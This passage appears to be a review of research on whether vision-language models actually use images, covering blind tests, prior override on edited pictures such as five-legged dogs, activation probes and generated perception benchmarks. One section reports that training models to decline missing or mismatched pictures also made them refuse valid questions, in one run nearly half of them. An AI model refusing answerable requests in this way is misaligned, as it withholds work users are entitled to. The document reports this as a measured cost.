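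A small gap has more than one possible cause. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, with and without images. The images raised scores by an average of 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but only 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, where the three models in the table gained between 17 and 40 points. The two studies tested different models, but Asadi and colleagues also let theirs reason at length, while Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens. On MMMU-Pro, their models averaged 10% even with images, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the limit cut many answers off. A model without enough tokens to reason about an image may gain nothing from it, even when the question requires the image.

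Chance also distorts counts of the questions that at least one model can answer without the image. In the same experiment, for 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of the five models gave the right answer without the image. Five independent random guessers would have reached 69.9% on the same measure. The 17.5% figure for open-ended questions other than yes-or-no ones is more informative, since random guessing hardly ever produces the right words.

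### Telling the model to guess

Blind scores also depend on whether the prompt says that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues repeated the blind test with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, this time telling the model that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse with the added text in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

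They conclude that the model has two modes. In one, it is told that the picture is missing and reasons cautiously from the question. In the other, it behaves as if it had a picture and also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. This is possible, but the added text both told the model that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, and the request to guess may have led it to reason less carefully. A third prompt that announces the missing picture but asks for careful work would help to separate the two explanations.

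Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This fits the idea of hidden patterns better than the previous result does. A benchmark's name carries no medical information, so the model had probably learned general patterns in these benchmarks, or some of the actual questions, during training.

Benchmark designers often tell a model to guess to find questions that don't need the image. Because of the drop, whatever its cause, they will miss some questions that the same model could have answered without the image under an ordinary prompt.

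### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also ran the older kind of partial-input test, in which the blind model first trains on the benchmark's own questions. They used ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights and no image input, on 100,000 of the public training questions and their answers. The model was released about nine months before ReXVQA.

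A model that had never processed an X-ray outscored all the leading vision-language models on ReXVQA's private test questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of its answers, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The fine-tuned model had an advantage over the radiologists. It had learned the question-writers' habits from 100,000 examples, and the private test came from nearly the same distribution, while the radiologists had to rely on the X-rays. The result shows that scoring above radiologists on this benchmark isn't evidence that a model can read X-rays, though it doesn't show how the other vision-language models reached their answers.

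The text helps even without such training. The five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested averaged 61% on ReXVQA without the X-rays and 74% with them. After subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores, the score without X-rays is 0.73 times the score with them.

### Newly written examinations

Models may score well without the image because they have already trained on the questions. This is less likely with newly written tests. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) used Spain's January 2026 exams for selecting medical, nursing, psychology and pharmacy graduates for specialist training. These questions probably weren't in the training data, though similar ones from earlier years may well have been. The researchers tested 12 configurations: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5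 models, each with two prompts.

The tests allow a useful comparison between questions given with and without their pictures. The medical examination's picture questions were entered by hand, with the pictures, while the nursing and pharmacy questions went through an automatic text-only system that left the pictures out.

| Examination | Picture questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, pictures supplied | 89.9% | 96.6% |
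| Nursing and pharmacy, pictures withheld | 71.2% | 95.1% |

Without the pictures, the models scored about 24 points lower on picture questions than on the others; with them, the gap was about 7 points. The 71.2% they scored without the pictures is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Careless question-writing explains little of this, since always choosing the longest option would have scored only 34.6% across the four examinations. The models more likely combined medical knowledge with the written case description, so a high score without the pictures doesn't require leaked questions.

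The 71.2% is probably too high. It covers 24 questions and omits ten nursing questions with pictures, for which the researchers had no usable data on human candidates. The published totals imply that GPT-5.2 at high effort got at most one of those ten right. If every configuration had done the same, the blind score on all 34 questions would have been at most about 53%. The examinations also differ in subject and difficulty, so the difference between the two rows of the table can't be attributed entirely to the pictures.

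### Do blind scores show that models ignore images?

Partial-input tests on sentences raised three separate claims: that a system could pass the test without the intended ability, that a particular model passes it that way, and that the model lacks the ability. A blind score above chance supports the first claim, but only up to that score. GPT-5.1's blind score of 47.9% on MMMU-Pro shows that text is enough for many of the questions, though not for a score of 76.0%. On ReXVQA, the text-only model got the top score, so the first claim is fully supported.

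The second claim doesn't follow, because when the text and the picture both point to the right answer, removing the picture doesn't reveal which of them the model used. A model that uses the picture for every MMMU-Pro question and one that uses it only when the text doesn't settle the answer could both score 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them. Asadi and colleagues call the blind score the "non-visual component" of a model's performance, but this assumes that each right answer comes from one source or the other.

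The scores limit how often GPT-5.1 can have ignored the images. It answered about 1,315 questions correctly with the images and 829 without them, so it must have got at least 486 of the 1,315 wrong without the images. Some of these may be luck, because the model's answers vary from run to run, but luck can't explain an overall gain this large. On the questions that none of three models had answered correctly without the images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with them. The model therefore uses the images for a large part of the test, but how it handles the rest is still unknown.

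Asadi and colleagues accept much of this, and write that they don't claim models never use images. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that a system isn't basing its reasoning on the picture if removing the picture doesn't meaningfully change its outputs. The refrigerator of ordinary height is a counterexample, because a model that measures it in the photograph will give about the same answer as it would by guessing without the photograph.

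A blind test includes no image, so it can't establish the third claim, that the model is unable to see.

### Looking inside the models

A model's internal activity might show whether it used the picture, even if its answers can't. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 vision-language model with 32 billion weights, as they answered questions with the pictures present.

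1. They ran each question with and without its picture.
2. They labelled the response with the picture "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the response without the picture expressed uncertainty or said that the picture was needed.
3. They reworded each question four times and looked for cases in which different wordings of the same question, about the same picture, led to different labels.
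4. They trained probes to predict the label. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) as input.

On three benchmarks, the basic probes, trained on activations from the runs with images, reached 65% to 75% for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen. Guessing would be right half the time. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 58% to 67% for Ovis and 45% to 59% for Qwen. The activations therefore contained some information about the label beyond the wording of the response, although on MedXpertQA the Ovis probe was barely better than the word-based classifier.

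Another type of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the picture, and it reached 71% to 97%. However, the activations covered the model's own response, and the label depended on whether the response without the picture indicated that something was missing. A probe could score well by detecting this in the response, without measuring anything about how the model behaves when it has the picture.

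The labels are a more basic problem, because a model that gives the usual height for an ordinary refrigerator would be labeled mirage-like even if it used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a proxy for what they want to measure and that their evidence is correlational.

They also suggest that mirages have two different causes. In one, the text makes the answer likely and the model simply gives it. In the other, the text isn't enough, and the model forms something like an internal picture and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ given the question $Q$ with its probability given only "What is the answer?", written $Q_\varnothing$:

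$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing).$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the right answer less likely. The basic probes also worked best on VQA-RAD, so Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that its mirages come mainly from internal pictures. However, VQA-RAD differs from the other two benchmarks in other ways, including its short questions and many yes-or-no answers. Nobody has yet shown an internal picture directly, for example by altering the activations and observing a matching change in the description.

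### Detecting missing pictures and teaching models to decline

The training objective helps to explain why models answer questions about missing pictures. Ahmed and colleagues compared the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images, and proved that their average losses differ by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V),$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty about the answer $A$ given the question $Q$, with or without the picture $V$. If "yes" is right for half the questions of some kind and the picture always settles the matter, ignoring the picture costs 0.69 per question. If "yes" is right for 98% of them, it costs only 0.10. Training therefore does little to discourage a model from ignoring pictures when answers are predictable, although the best model would still use them.

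Mirages need a further explanation, because a model that uses every picture it receives could still invent one when it receives none. Ordinary training data pair each question with the right picture, so the loss never depends on how the model responds when the picture is missing or mismatched.

One remedy is to check the picture before releasing an answer. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on questions with the right picture, a wrong picture of the same kind, a wrong picture of a different kind, or a black one. They report mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% as a share of all inputs, but a quarter of the inputs had the right picture, so the rate could not exceed 75%. When the picture was wrong or black, the models answered between 76% and 100% of the time.

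The detector is a separate CLIP model that compares the question with each patch of the picture, layer by layer. When theiquestion and picture are related, the best-matching patches tend to grow more similar to the question in the later layers. Used alone, this check missed about 10% of unsuitable inputs. The detector correctly sorted 83.5% of all inputs as related, unrelated or blank.

Ahmed and colleagues changed the models instead. They first trained the connector, in a separate step, to match questions with their pictures. They then showed the model each training question with the same four kinds of picture and trained it to answer only when the picture was right and to decline otherwise. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the mirage rate on unsuitable pictures fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%.

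The training made models decline some valid questions too. The share of valid pictures on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to answer rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, averaged over four training runs. In one run with InternVL3-8B, that share reached 44.3%, and accuracy on valid pictures fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to decline black pictures much better than wrong pictures of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Its mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black pictures, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong ones. Rejecting the wrong X-ray requires a model to compare what it shows with the question, whereas a black picture can be rejected without reading the question.

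Further experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B show that a model can easily learn a shortcut for when to decline. Fine-tuning it on valid pictures alone raised its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. When the researchers added black pictures to the training data but no wrong ones, the model declined to answer every test question that came with a black picture but still answered 91.6% of those that came with a wrong picture.

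## When the image contradicts what the model expects

Blind tests don't show whether a model follows a picture when it receives one. Balanced pairs, like those in VQA v2, help test this by keeping the question the same while changing the picture and the right answer. Newer tests add pictures that contradict general knowledge, such as a dog with five legs. Prior override is the failure in which a model gives the answer that the wording and general knowledge make likely (its language prior) even though the picture shows something else.

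### Dogs with five legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had an image generator draw well-known animals and then add a leg to each. After discarding poor pictures, they kept 23 of three-legged birds and 68 of five-legged mammals. They also added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars or stripes on flags, removed or replaced chess pieces, added or removed rows on game boards, and altered optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong. Their questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests had often put the false expectation into the question, so the wording could have caused the errors in those tests.

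Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the edited ones, where 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact. Accuracy was 2.12% on questions about animals' legs. The 17.05% average includes some unaltered illusions, for which the familiar answer was right. Without these, the average would be about 13%.

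These figures don't all measure reliance on knowledge. A model that knows dogs have four legs can answer correctly about an ordinary dog without counting, so the perfect scores on unedited pictures don't show that the models can count legs. Most edits also change the number by one, so a model that tries to count but misses a thin extra leg will also give the usual number. The models had trouble even when the task didn't involve outside knowledge. In Vo and colleagues' seventh task, a grid of shapes in which one cell breaks the pattern, they counted the contents of the odd cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers fitted the surrounding pattern.

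A simple classifier trained on the image encoders' output reached 95.26% accuracy on leg counting, so the encoders did register the extra leg, and a failure to detect it can't fully explain the models' errors. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. Telling the models to rely only on details in the image barely helped.

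Vo and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on other edited pictures and found that the effect varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, edited pictures | Expected answer given for edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
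| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
| Medicine | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

GPT-5 did better on industrial pictures after the edit than before it, so a low counting score doesn't show how a model handles pictures in general.

### Scoring both pictures together

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same idea to ordinary photographs. It uses pairs of captioned photographs that models such as CLIP matched with the wrong captions. ChatGPT used the captions to write two questions for each pair, with opposite answers for the two photographs, and two people then checked every answer. Pairing each photograph with each question gives a group of four items, so the 7,600 English items form 1,900 groups.

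A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the yes-or-no items right, the same as guessing, but it scores zero if it must answer correctly for both photographs to get credit. A random guesser gets both right with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 25\%$, and all four combinations in a group right with probability $(\tfrac12)^4 = 6.25\%$.

The scores also reveal how often a model repeats itself. Giving the same answer for both photographs makes exactly one of the two answers right. If $A$ is the accuracy on single items and $P$ the share of questions answered correctly for both photographs, the share $S$ with repeated answers follows from

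$$A = P + \tfrac{1}{2}S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = 2(A - P).$$

The last column applies this formula to the published scores.

| | Single items | Both photographs | All four | Same answer for both photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 50% |
| Constant answer | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
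| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 31% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 25% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 6% |

LLaVA-1.5 repeated its answer more often than random guessing would. o3 was wrong about both photographs only about 1% of the time, so nearly all its errors were repeats. A model could repeat its answer because it ignores the photographs or because it fails to detect how they differ. The second is a real possibility with pairs that CLIP confuses.

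A further experiment in *NaturalBench* suggests that many models extract more information from images than their answers show. A model may favour "yes" for both photographs but still give "yes" a higher probability for the right one. The researchers therefore shifted the threshold between the two answers in each group so that the model had to give each answer twice. GPT-4o's score on whole groups rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The adjustment also makes guessing easier, because there are only six ways to place two "yes" answers among four items, so the chance level rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 6. That accounts for only about ten points of the 35-point rise.

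Krojer and colleagues (2025) built the equivalent for video, a benchmark called Minimal Video Pairs. It has 55,000 questions about physical events and pairs each video with a nearly identical one that needs a different answer (*Embodied AI Agents*, 2025). A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos (*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, 2026). The best model scored 40.2%, people scored 92.9%, and guessing would score 25%.

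Newer models still struggle with matched videos, at least on harder tasks. *PhysMind* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on pairs of videos in which objects start from the same positions but differ in a hidden mechanical property, so different things happen next. GPT-5.5 got both videos right in 22.4% of pairs, about the same as guessing (22.9%). The task requires prediction as well as perception, so the score doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 ignored the videos.

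A score well below chance is more revealing. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave video-generating models two nearly identical opening frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, such as a seesaw tipping one way or the other. No model got both right in more than 5.3% of simulated pairs. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, but the models generated the same outcome for both frames in 89% of the simulated pairs that had a clear result.

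### Asking for the picture or for knowledge

A model that answers "four" about a five-legged dog may have taken the question to be about dogs in general. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, removed this ambiguity by telling the model whether to answer from the image or from general knowledge. They assembled 3,049 examples in which a picture contradicts general knowledge about surroundings, colour, number, size or weight. One shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert. Each model received every question twice, once with the instruction "Consider only the image" and once with "Ignore the image". It passed only if it preferred the picture's answer the first time and the usual answer the second time. A model that guessed between the two answers would pass 25% of the time, and one that gave the same answer under both instructions would never pass.

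Six small open models averaged 14.7%. They followed the picture 45.7% of the time when told to, and their knowledge 68.9% of the time when told to. A model that makes the same choice under both instructions satisfies exactly one of them, so the share of examples on which the instruction made no difference was

$$45.7 + 68.9 - 2 \times 14.7 = 85.2\%.$$

The models therefore failed mainly at switching between their knowledge and the picture, and they failed in both directions. They tended to rely on knowledge for surroundings, numbers and weights, but on the picture for colours and sizes. One model was told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind, but still gave the colour as red.

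When a sentence replaced the picture and stated the same odd fact, the pass rate was 43.4%. The models ignored a sentence (69.5%) about as well as they ignored a picture, but they followed a sentence (73.9%) far more often than they followed a picture. The comparison favours text, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the sentence states the answer outright while the model has to work it out from the picture.

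To check whether the unusual detail gets lost inside the models, the researchers trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the language model's final-layer vectors. The generator learned only from ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to add extra legs on its own. People found the abnormal number of legs in 93.4% to 97.8% of the redrawn animals from Vo and colleagues' test. The three models that supplied the vectors, two of them from 2026, had scored close to zero on the original pictures. The vectors therefore still contained the information, although the generator used a network trained to extract it, which the answering model doesn't have.

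Li and colleagues could also set the preference directly. They learned a direction $u$, a vector of length 1, in the space of a layer's activations $h$, and replaced the part of $h$ that lies along it with a fixed number $c$:

$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^{\top})\,h + c\,u.$$

One value of $c$ favoured the picture and another favoured knowledge. Using these values with no instruction in the prompt raised the pass rate to 37.7%, while using a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. Fine-tuning on the questions about surroundings worked better, with a pass rate of 52.7%, but it helped least with numbers and weights.

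### Clear pictures and strong expectations

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied what determines whether a model follows the picture or its prior. They collected 2,320 conflicts between the two and tested eleven open models with eight designs. In one picture, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. A conflict counted for a model only if the model preferred the expected answer without the picture. Most of the results come from WHOOPS, a collection of deliberately strange images, which supplied 391 to 425 valid conflicts per model.

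Their main measurement is the margin,

$$m = z_{\text{image}} - z_{\text{prior}},$$

where $z$ is a logit, the score a model computes for a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The two values belong to the first token of the answer that the picture supports and the first token of the one that the prior supports. A margin of 0 means that the model finds them equally likely, and a margin of 1 means that the picture's answer is 2.7 times as likely. With clear pictures, the picture's answer won in 64% to 82% of conflicts, so override was the exception for all eleven models. That is a very different picture from the 2% on extra legs, and it suggests that counting is an unusually hard case.

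Vankadaru and DuTell then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted the equation

$$\log \frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{prior wins})} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c.$$

Here $\tau$ is the picture's clarity, which for a blur of radius $\sigma$ is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, and $\pi$ is the strength of the prior, measured as the margin in favour of the expected answer when the model receives no picture. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $a$ is 0.31 and $b$ is 0.22. A blur of radius 8 lowers $\log\tau$ by $\ln 65 \approx 4.2$, which multiplies the odds that the model answers according to the picture by about 0.27. Strengthening the prior by one logit multiplies those odds by about 0.80.

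Both weights were clearly positive on ten of the eleven models, but the prior weight was uncertain on Gemma-3. On most models the two effects did not interact, so blur reduced the odds by about the same factor whether the prior was weak or strong. On three models, the researchers added words before the statement to strengthen or weaken the prior. The decisions changed as predicted, which is evidence that the prior is a cause of the decisions.

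But together, clarity and prior strength explain only 3% to 10% of the variation in new cases (measured as deviance, a standard error measure for yes-or-no outcomes). The equation describes a tendency across hundreds of pictures but barely helps predict what a model will do with any one of them.

Blurring full-size pictures can give misleading results in such experiments, because several models shrink every picture before processing it, which removes most of the blur. For three of these models, clarity seemed to have almost no effect until the researchers blurred the pictures at the size the model uses.

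### The eagle on the pirate's shoulder

If a model is responding to the evidence in a picture, the object that contradicts the prior should matter most. Vankadaru and DuTell outlined that object automatically and edited either it or the rest of the picture. On ten of the eleven models, degrading the object lowered the margin more than degrading everything else, although the object typically filled only about a tenth of the picture. Graying an equal area elsewhere hardly changed the margin. On the nine models for which they counted reversals, graying the object reversed only 5.9% to 11.2% of the decisions in which the model had followed the picture.

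When the picture was blurred, restoring only the object's pixels raised the picture's win rate by 10 to 35 points on all nine models tested, while restoring an equal area elsewhere did little. Vankadaru and DuTell had predicted that sharpening the object or increasing its contrast in an already clear picture would also raise the win rate, but this prediction failed on all nine models. Cropping a clear picture to the object lowered the win rate on eight of them.

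To trace the evidence inside the models, they ran each model on a picture and on a greyscale copy. The greyscale copy usually lowered the margin. They then reran the original picture, overwriting some of the activations with those from the greyscale run. If this reproduced the drop, the evidence must have passed through the overwritten activations. In the early layers, the evidence was at the positions of the image's vectors. Between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model, it moved to the position from which the model produces its answer.

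Attention heads, which move information between positions, carry evidence from the picture into the answer. The researchers used half of the conflicts to pick the 20 heads that contributed most, then tested those heads on the other half. On seven of the eight designs, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the picture. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%.

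Strengthening the heads worked less well than the results of disabling them might suggest. Tripling each head's deviation from its average restored the picture's answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where the prior had overridden it. On a second collection of conflicts, this beat strengthening random heads on five of nine models, but it also reversed too many decisions that had followed the picture. The evidence took the same route when picture and prior agreed, so there seems to be no separate override mechanism to switch off.

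Some of these findings may apply only to strange pictures. On NaturalBench's ordinary photographs, three LLaVA models lost 22 to 37 points of accuracy when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without seeing it. But that answer was mostly a habitual "yes" or "no" that didn't draw on knowledge about the object, and the object no longer mattered more than the rest of the photograph.

### The newest models

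Vankadaru and DuTell also gave the WHOOPS conflicts to three leading models of late 2026. The table shows how often each followed the picture.

| Model | Clear | Strongest blur | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0% | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1% | 90.8% | 92.4% |

These percentages leave out replies that matched neither answer, which were 10% to 12% of the replies to clear pictures. Counting them all as failures would lower the three models' percentages to between about 79% and 86%, although some of those replies may have described the picture correctly in other words. Picture clarity affected all three models. The effect of prior strength was evident only for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose prior strength the researchers had to estimate from the open models' priors.

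*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested slightly older models on pictures from the same collection, and they did far worse. Given only the picture and a question, six models scored between 8.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 56.3% (Gemini 2.5). The gap between the older and newer models doesn't measure a year's progress, because the scoring was different and a language model had written these questions so that common sense would suggest an answer.

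GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% on those questions, and 7.9% when the prompt included a false sentence that supported the expected answer. Lai and Huang then split the task into two calls. In the first, GPT-5.1 described the picture without the false sentence in the prompt, and in the second it weighed its description against the sentence. It scored 84.2%, so it could get most of the relevant information from the pictures it had seemed to misread.

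### When trusting the prior is reasonable

As with the refrigerator in a blurred photograph, an expectation should sometimes outweigh a picture. Suppose that one dog picture in a thousand shows five legs. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing picture $V$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{five} \mid V)}{P(\text{four} \mid V)} = \frac{P(V \mid \text{five})}{P(V \mid \text{four})} \times \frac{P(\text{five})}{P(\text{four})}.$$

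If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of four legs, and a five-legged dog is ten times as likely as a four-legged one to produce a particular blurred picture, the odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of four legs, and "four" is the right answer. If a clear picture raises the likelihood ratio from ten to 100,000, five legs become 100 times as likely as four. Each result comes from multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior odds. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which is the form of Vankadaru and DuTell's equation. They didn't test whether the models give the two terms the right weights.

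By the same arithmetic, the encoder's 95.26% accuracy doesn't prove that a model which answers "four" is misusing the visual information it has. A classifier that reads the number of legs correctly 95% of the time provides evidence of only about 19 to 1, which isn't enough to overturn prior odds of 1,000 to 1. The evidence from the clearest pictures may be much stronger than the average, though.

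This defence doesn't cover a model told to consider only the image, since the prior is then irrelevant. It also assumes that all errors are equally serious. Tests made up entirely of conflicts exaggerate how often a prior misleads in daily use, but the purpose of a medical scan is to find the rare exception. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that a system could first run each question without the picture and flag cases where the prior is strong. Because prior strength explains so little, this warning would miss many cases where the prior overrides the picture.

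## Can the models perceive? Tests built to leave no shortcut

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may be unable to count the legs, or it may count them correctly but still answer from background knowledge about dogs. To test perception alone, researchers usually use computer-generated figures that background knowledge doesn't help with. The program that draws the figures records the right answers, and random settings produce figures that can't have been in the model's training data. If every answer is equally common, a model can't raise its score by favouring one. Designers can then run a blind control, which removes the images, to check that the text alone doesn't reveal the answers.

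Because a blind control misses giveaways inside the picture, designers also have to choose a property that no small part of the picture reveals.

### A property that no detail reveals

Zhou and colleagues built TopoPerception around topology, which studies properties that stretching and bending don't change, such as whether a figure is in one piece and how many holes it has. They argue that shape is a less safe basis for a test, because the curvature of a short stretch of outline is enough to tell a circle from a square. Mazes also have a weakness, because a model needs to find only one route to establish that two points are connected.

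They made the test as follows.

1. A program takes a square grid of $n \times n$ points and picks a random spanning tree, a set of links that joins all the points without forming a loop.
2. It draws each point as a block three pixels wide. With one-pixel strips between and around the blocks, the picture is $3n + (n + 1) = 4n + 1$ pixels wide.
3. The researchers sample 100 pictures from each of three topological classes.
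4. Every picture comes with the same question and the same five options. B, C and D stand for the three classes, while A and E are never right.

Larger grids make the test harder. At the easiest level, $n$ is 7 and the picture is 29 pixels wide, about the size of the handwritten digits that researchers use to test small networks. Even this grid has about $2 \times 10^{19}$ spanning trees, too many for a model to memorise.

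Since the text never changes, it can't point to the right answer. A model whose choices had nothing to do with the picture would have an expected accuracy of

$$\frac{p_B + p_C + p_D}{3},$$

where $p_B$ is the share of its answers that are B, and so on. That is 20% for a model that spreads its answers evenly over all five options and 33.3% for one that never picks A or E. The last column of the table turns the formula round to give the share of B, C and D answers that would produce each score.

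| Model | Accuracy | Implied share of B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 59% |
| o3 | 12.0% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 92% |

No model scored above 33.3%. Each model also chose its options in nearly the same proportions for all three classes of picture. This suggests that the pictures had little effect on the answers, and is better evidence of that than the scores are.

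Zhou and colleagues also note that within each company's models, the stronger reasoners scored lower, and they suggest that reasoning in words may distort what a model perceives. The formula gives a simpler explanation. When a model's answers are unrelated to the picture, its score only measures how often it picks an option that could be right. Because o3 strongly preferred A, its 12% is not evidence that it perceives less than GPT-4o.

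The study reports no scores for people and includes no easier version of the test that the models passed. The models may have failed to perceive the figures or may not have understood an unusual question about them.

### Two tests from 2024

BlindTest, an earlier set of generated figures, did include easier versions. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) used it to test four leading models on seven tasks with lines, circles, squares and letters, such as counting how often two lines cross. The models averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. The models scored 86.70% at judging whether two circles overlap but only 30.99% at counting interlocking pentagons.

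"Blind" is too strong a word. Most models did better when the shapes or letters were farther apart, and some scored close to 100%. They had trouble with exact positions when shapes were close together or overlapping, which is more like blurred vision.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) used photographs in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, but chose them to expose a particular weakness. They compared CLIP with image encoders trained only on pictures, and collected pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes similarly despite clear visual differences. They built the MMVP benchmark from questions about these pairs. According to a summary by the research team CREATIS-MYRIAD (2024), models struggled with simple questions about nine kinds of visual pattern, and most of the errors came from the encoder.

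The gap on MMVP has largely closed. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes MMVP, MMStar and CV-Bench as largely saturated, and concludes that current models can often read an image when the text offers no shortcut.

BlindTest's published scores stop at early reasoning models, which did no better than ordinary ones, so the scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026. Counting was still a weakness in mid-2026. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Blind-Spots-Bench* that no model scored above 60% at counting objects in images. They collected their questions by asking students for problems that leading chatbots got wrong in October 2025, so the figure exaggerates how often models miscount in ordinary use. The newer models did substantially better than their 2025 predecessors.

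### Tasks that take more than a glance

People solve many visual problems by looking repeatedly at different parts of a scene. Zhang and colleagues built ActiveVision, released in July 2026, to test whether models can do the same. Its 17 tasks include counting the closed loops in a tangle, following a chain of arrows and finding the outlines that differ between two panels. The positions, shapes and paths are random, which makes them hard to put into words. Twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, so a model that summarised the picture once and relied on that summary would lose information it needed.

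A program draws the exact geometry, and then an image generator redraws it as a realistic scene, turning the loops into ropes on driftwood. The redrawing evidently changed few of the right answers, since three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items. They took about half a minute per item.

The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine answers right (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 got three (3.5%). A count that was off by one got no credit. The models' counts fell further below the true number as that number grew. When they had to list the points along a path, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps.

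With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 2.4% of the items without the pictures, so the text alone is of very little help. But it also scored 2.4% with the pictures at that setting. The 10.6% came from the highest reasoning setting, for which the researchers report no test without the pictures. The difference between 10.6% and 2.4% therefore combines the effect of the pictures with the effect of more reasoning. With so few items, GPT-5.5's true rate at the highest setting could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, which is still far below the human score.

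### Scores of the newest models

ActiveVision's results predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026 with 522 open-ended questions about photographs and videos, such as whether two more books would fit on a shelf. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, and people scored 93.1%.

The gap is closing quickly. OpenAI's Sol models rose from 30.0% with GPT-5.6 to 46.6% with GPT-6.1, and Anthropic's Opus models rose from 23.5% with version 4.8 to 44.6% with version 5.5. The human score is probably higher than it would be on a random set of such questions, because the designers kept only questions on which all reviewers agreed.

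GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without the pictures and videos, and got only four questions right on all three attempts. For this control, Guo and colleagues told the model not to guess if it lacked information. Earlier blind tests showed that such wording can lower a score, so 6.6% may understate how often the model could answer without the pictures and videos. Even so, most of its score with them must depend on them.

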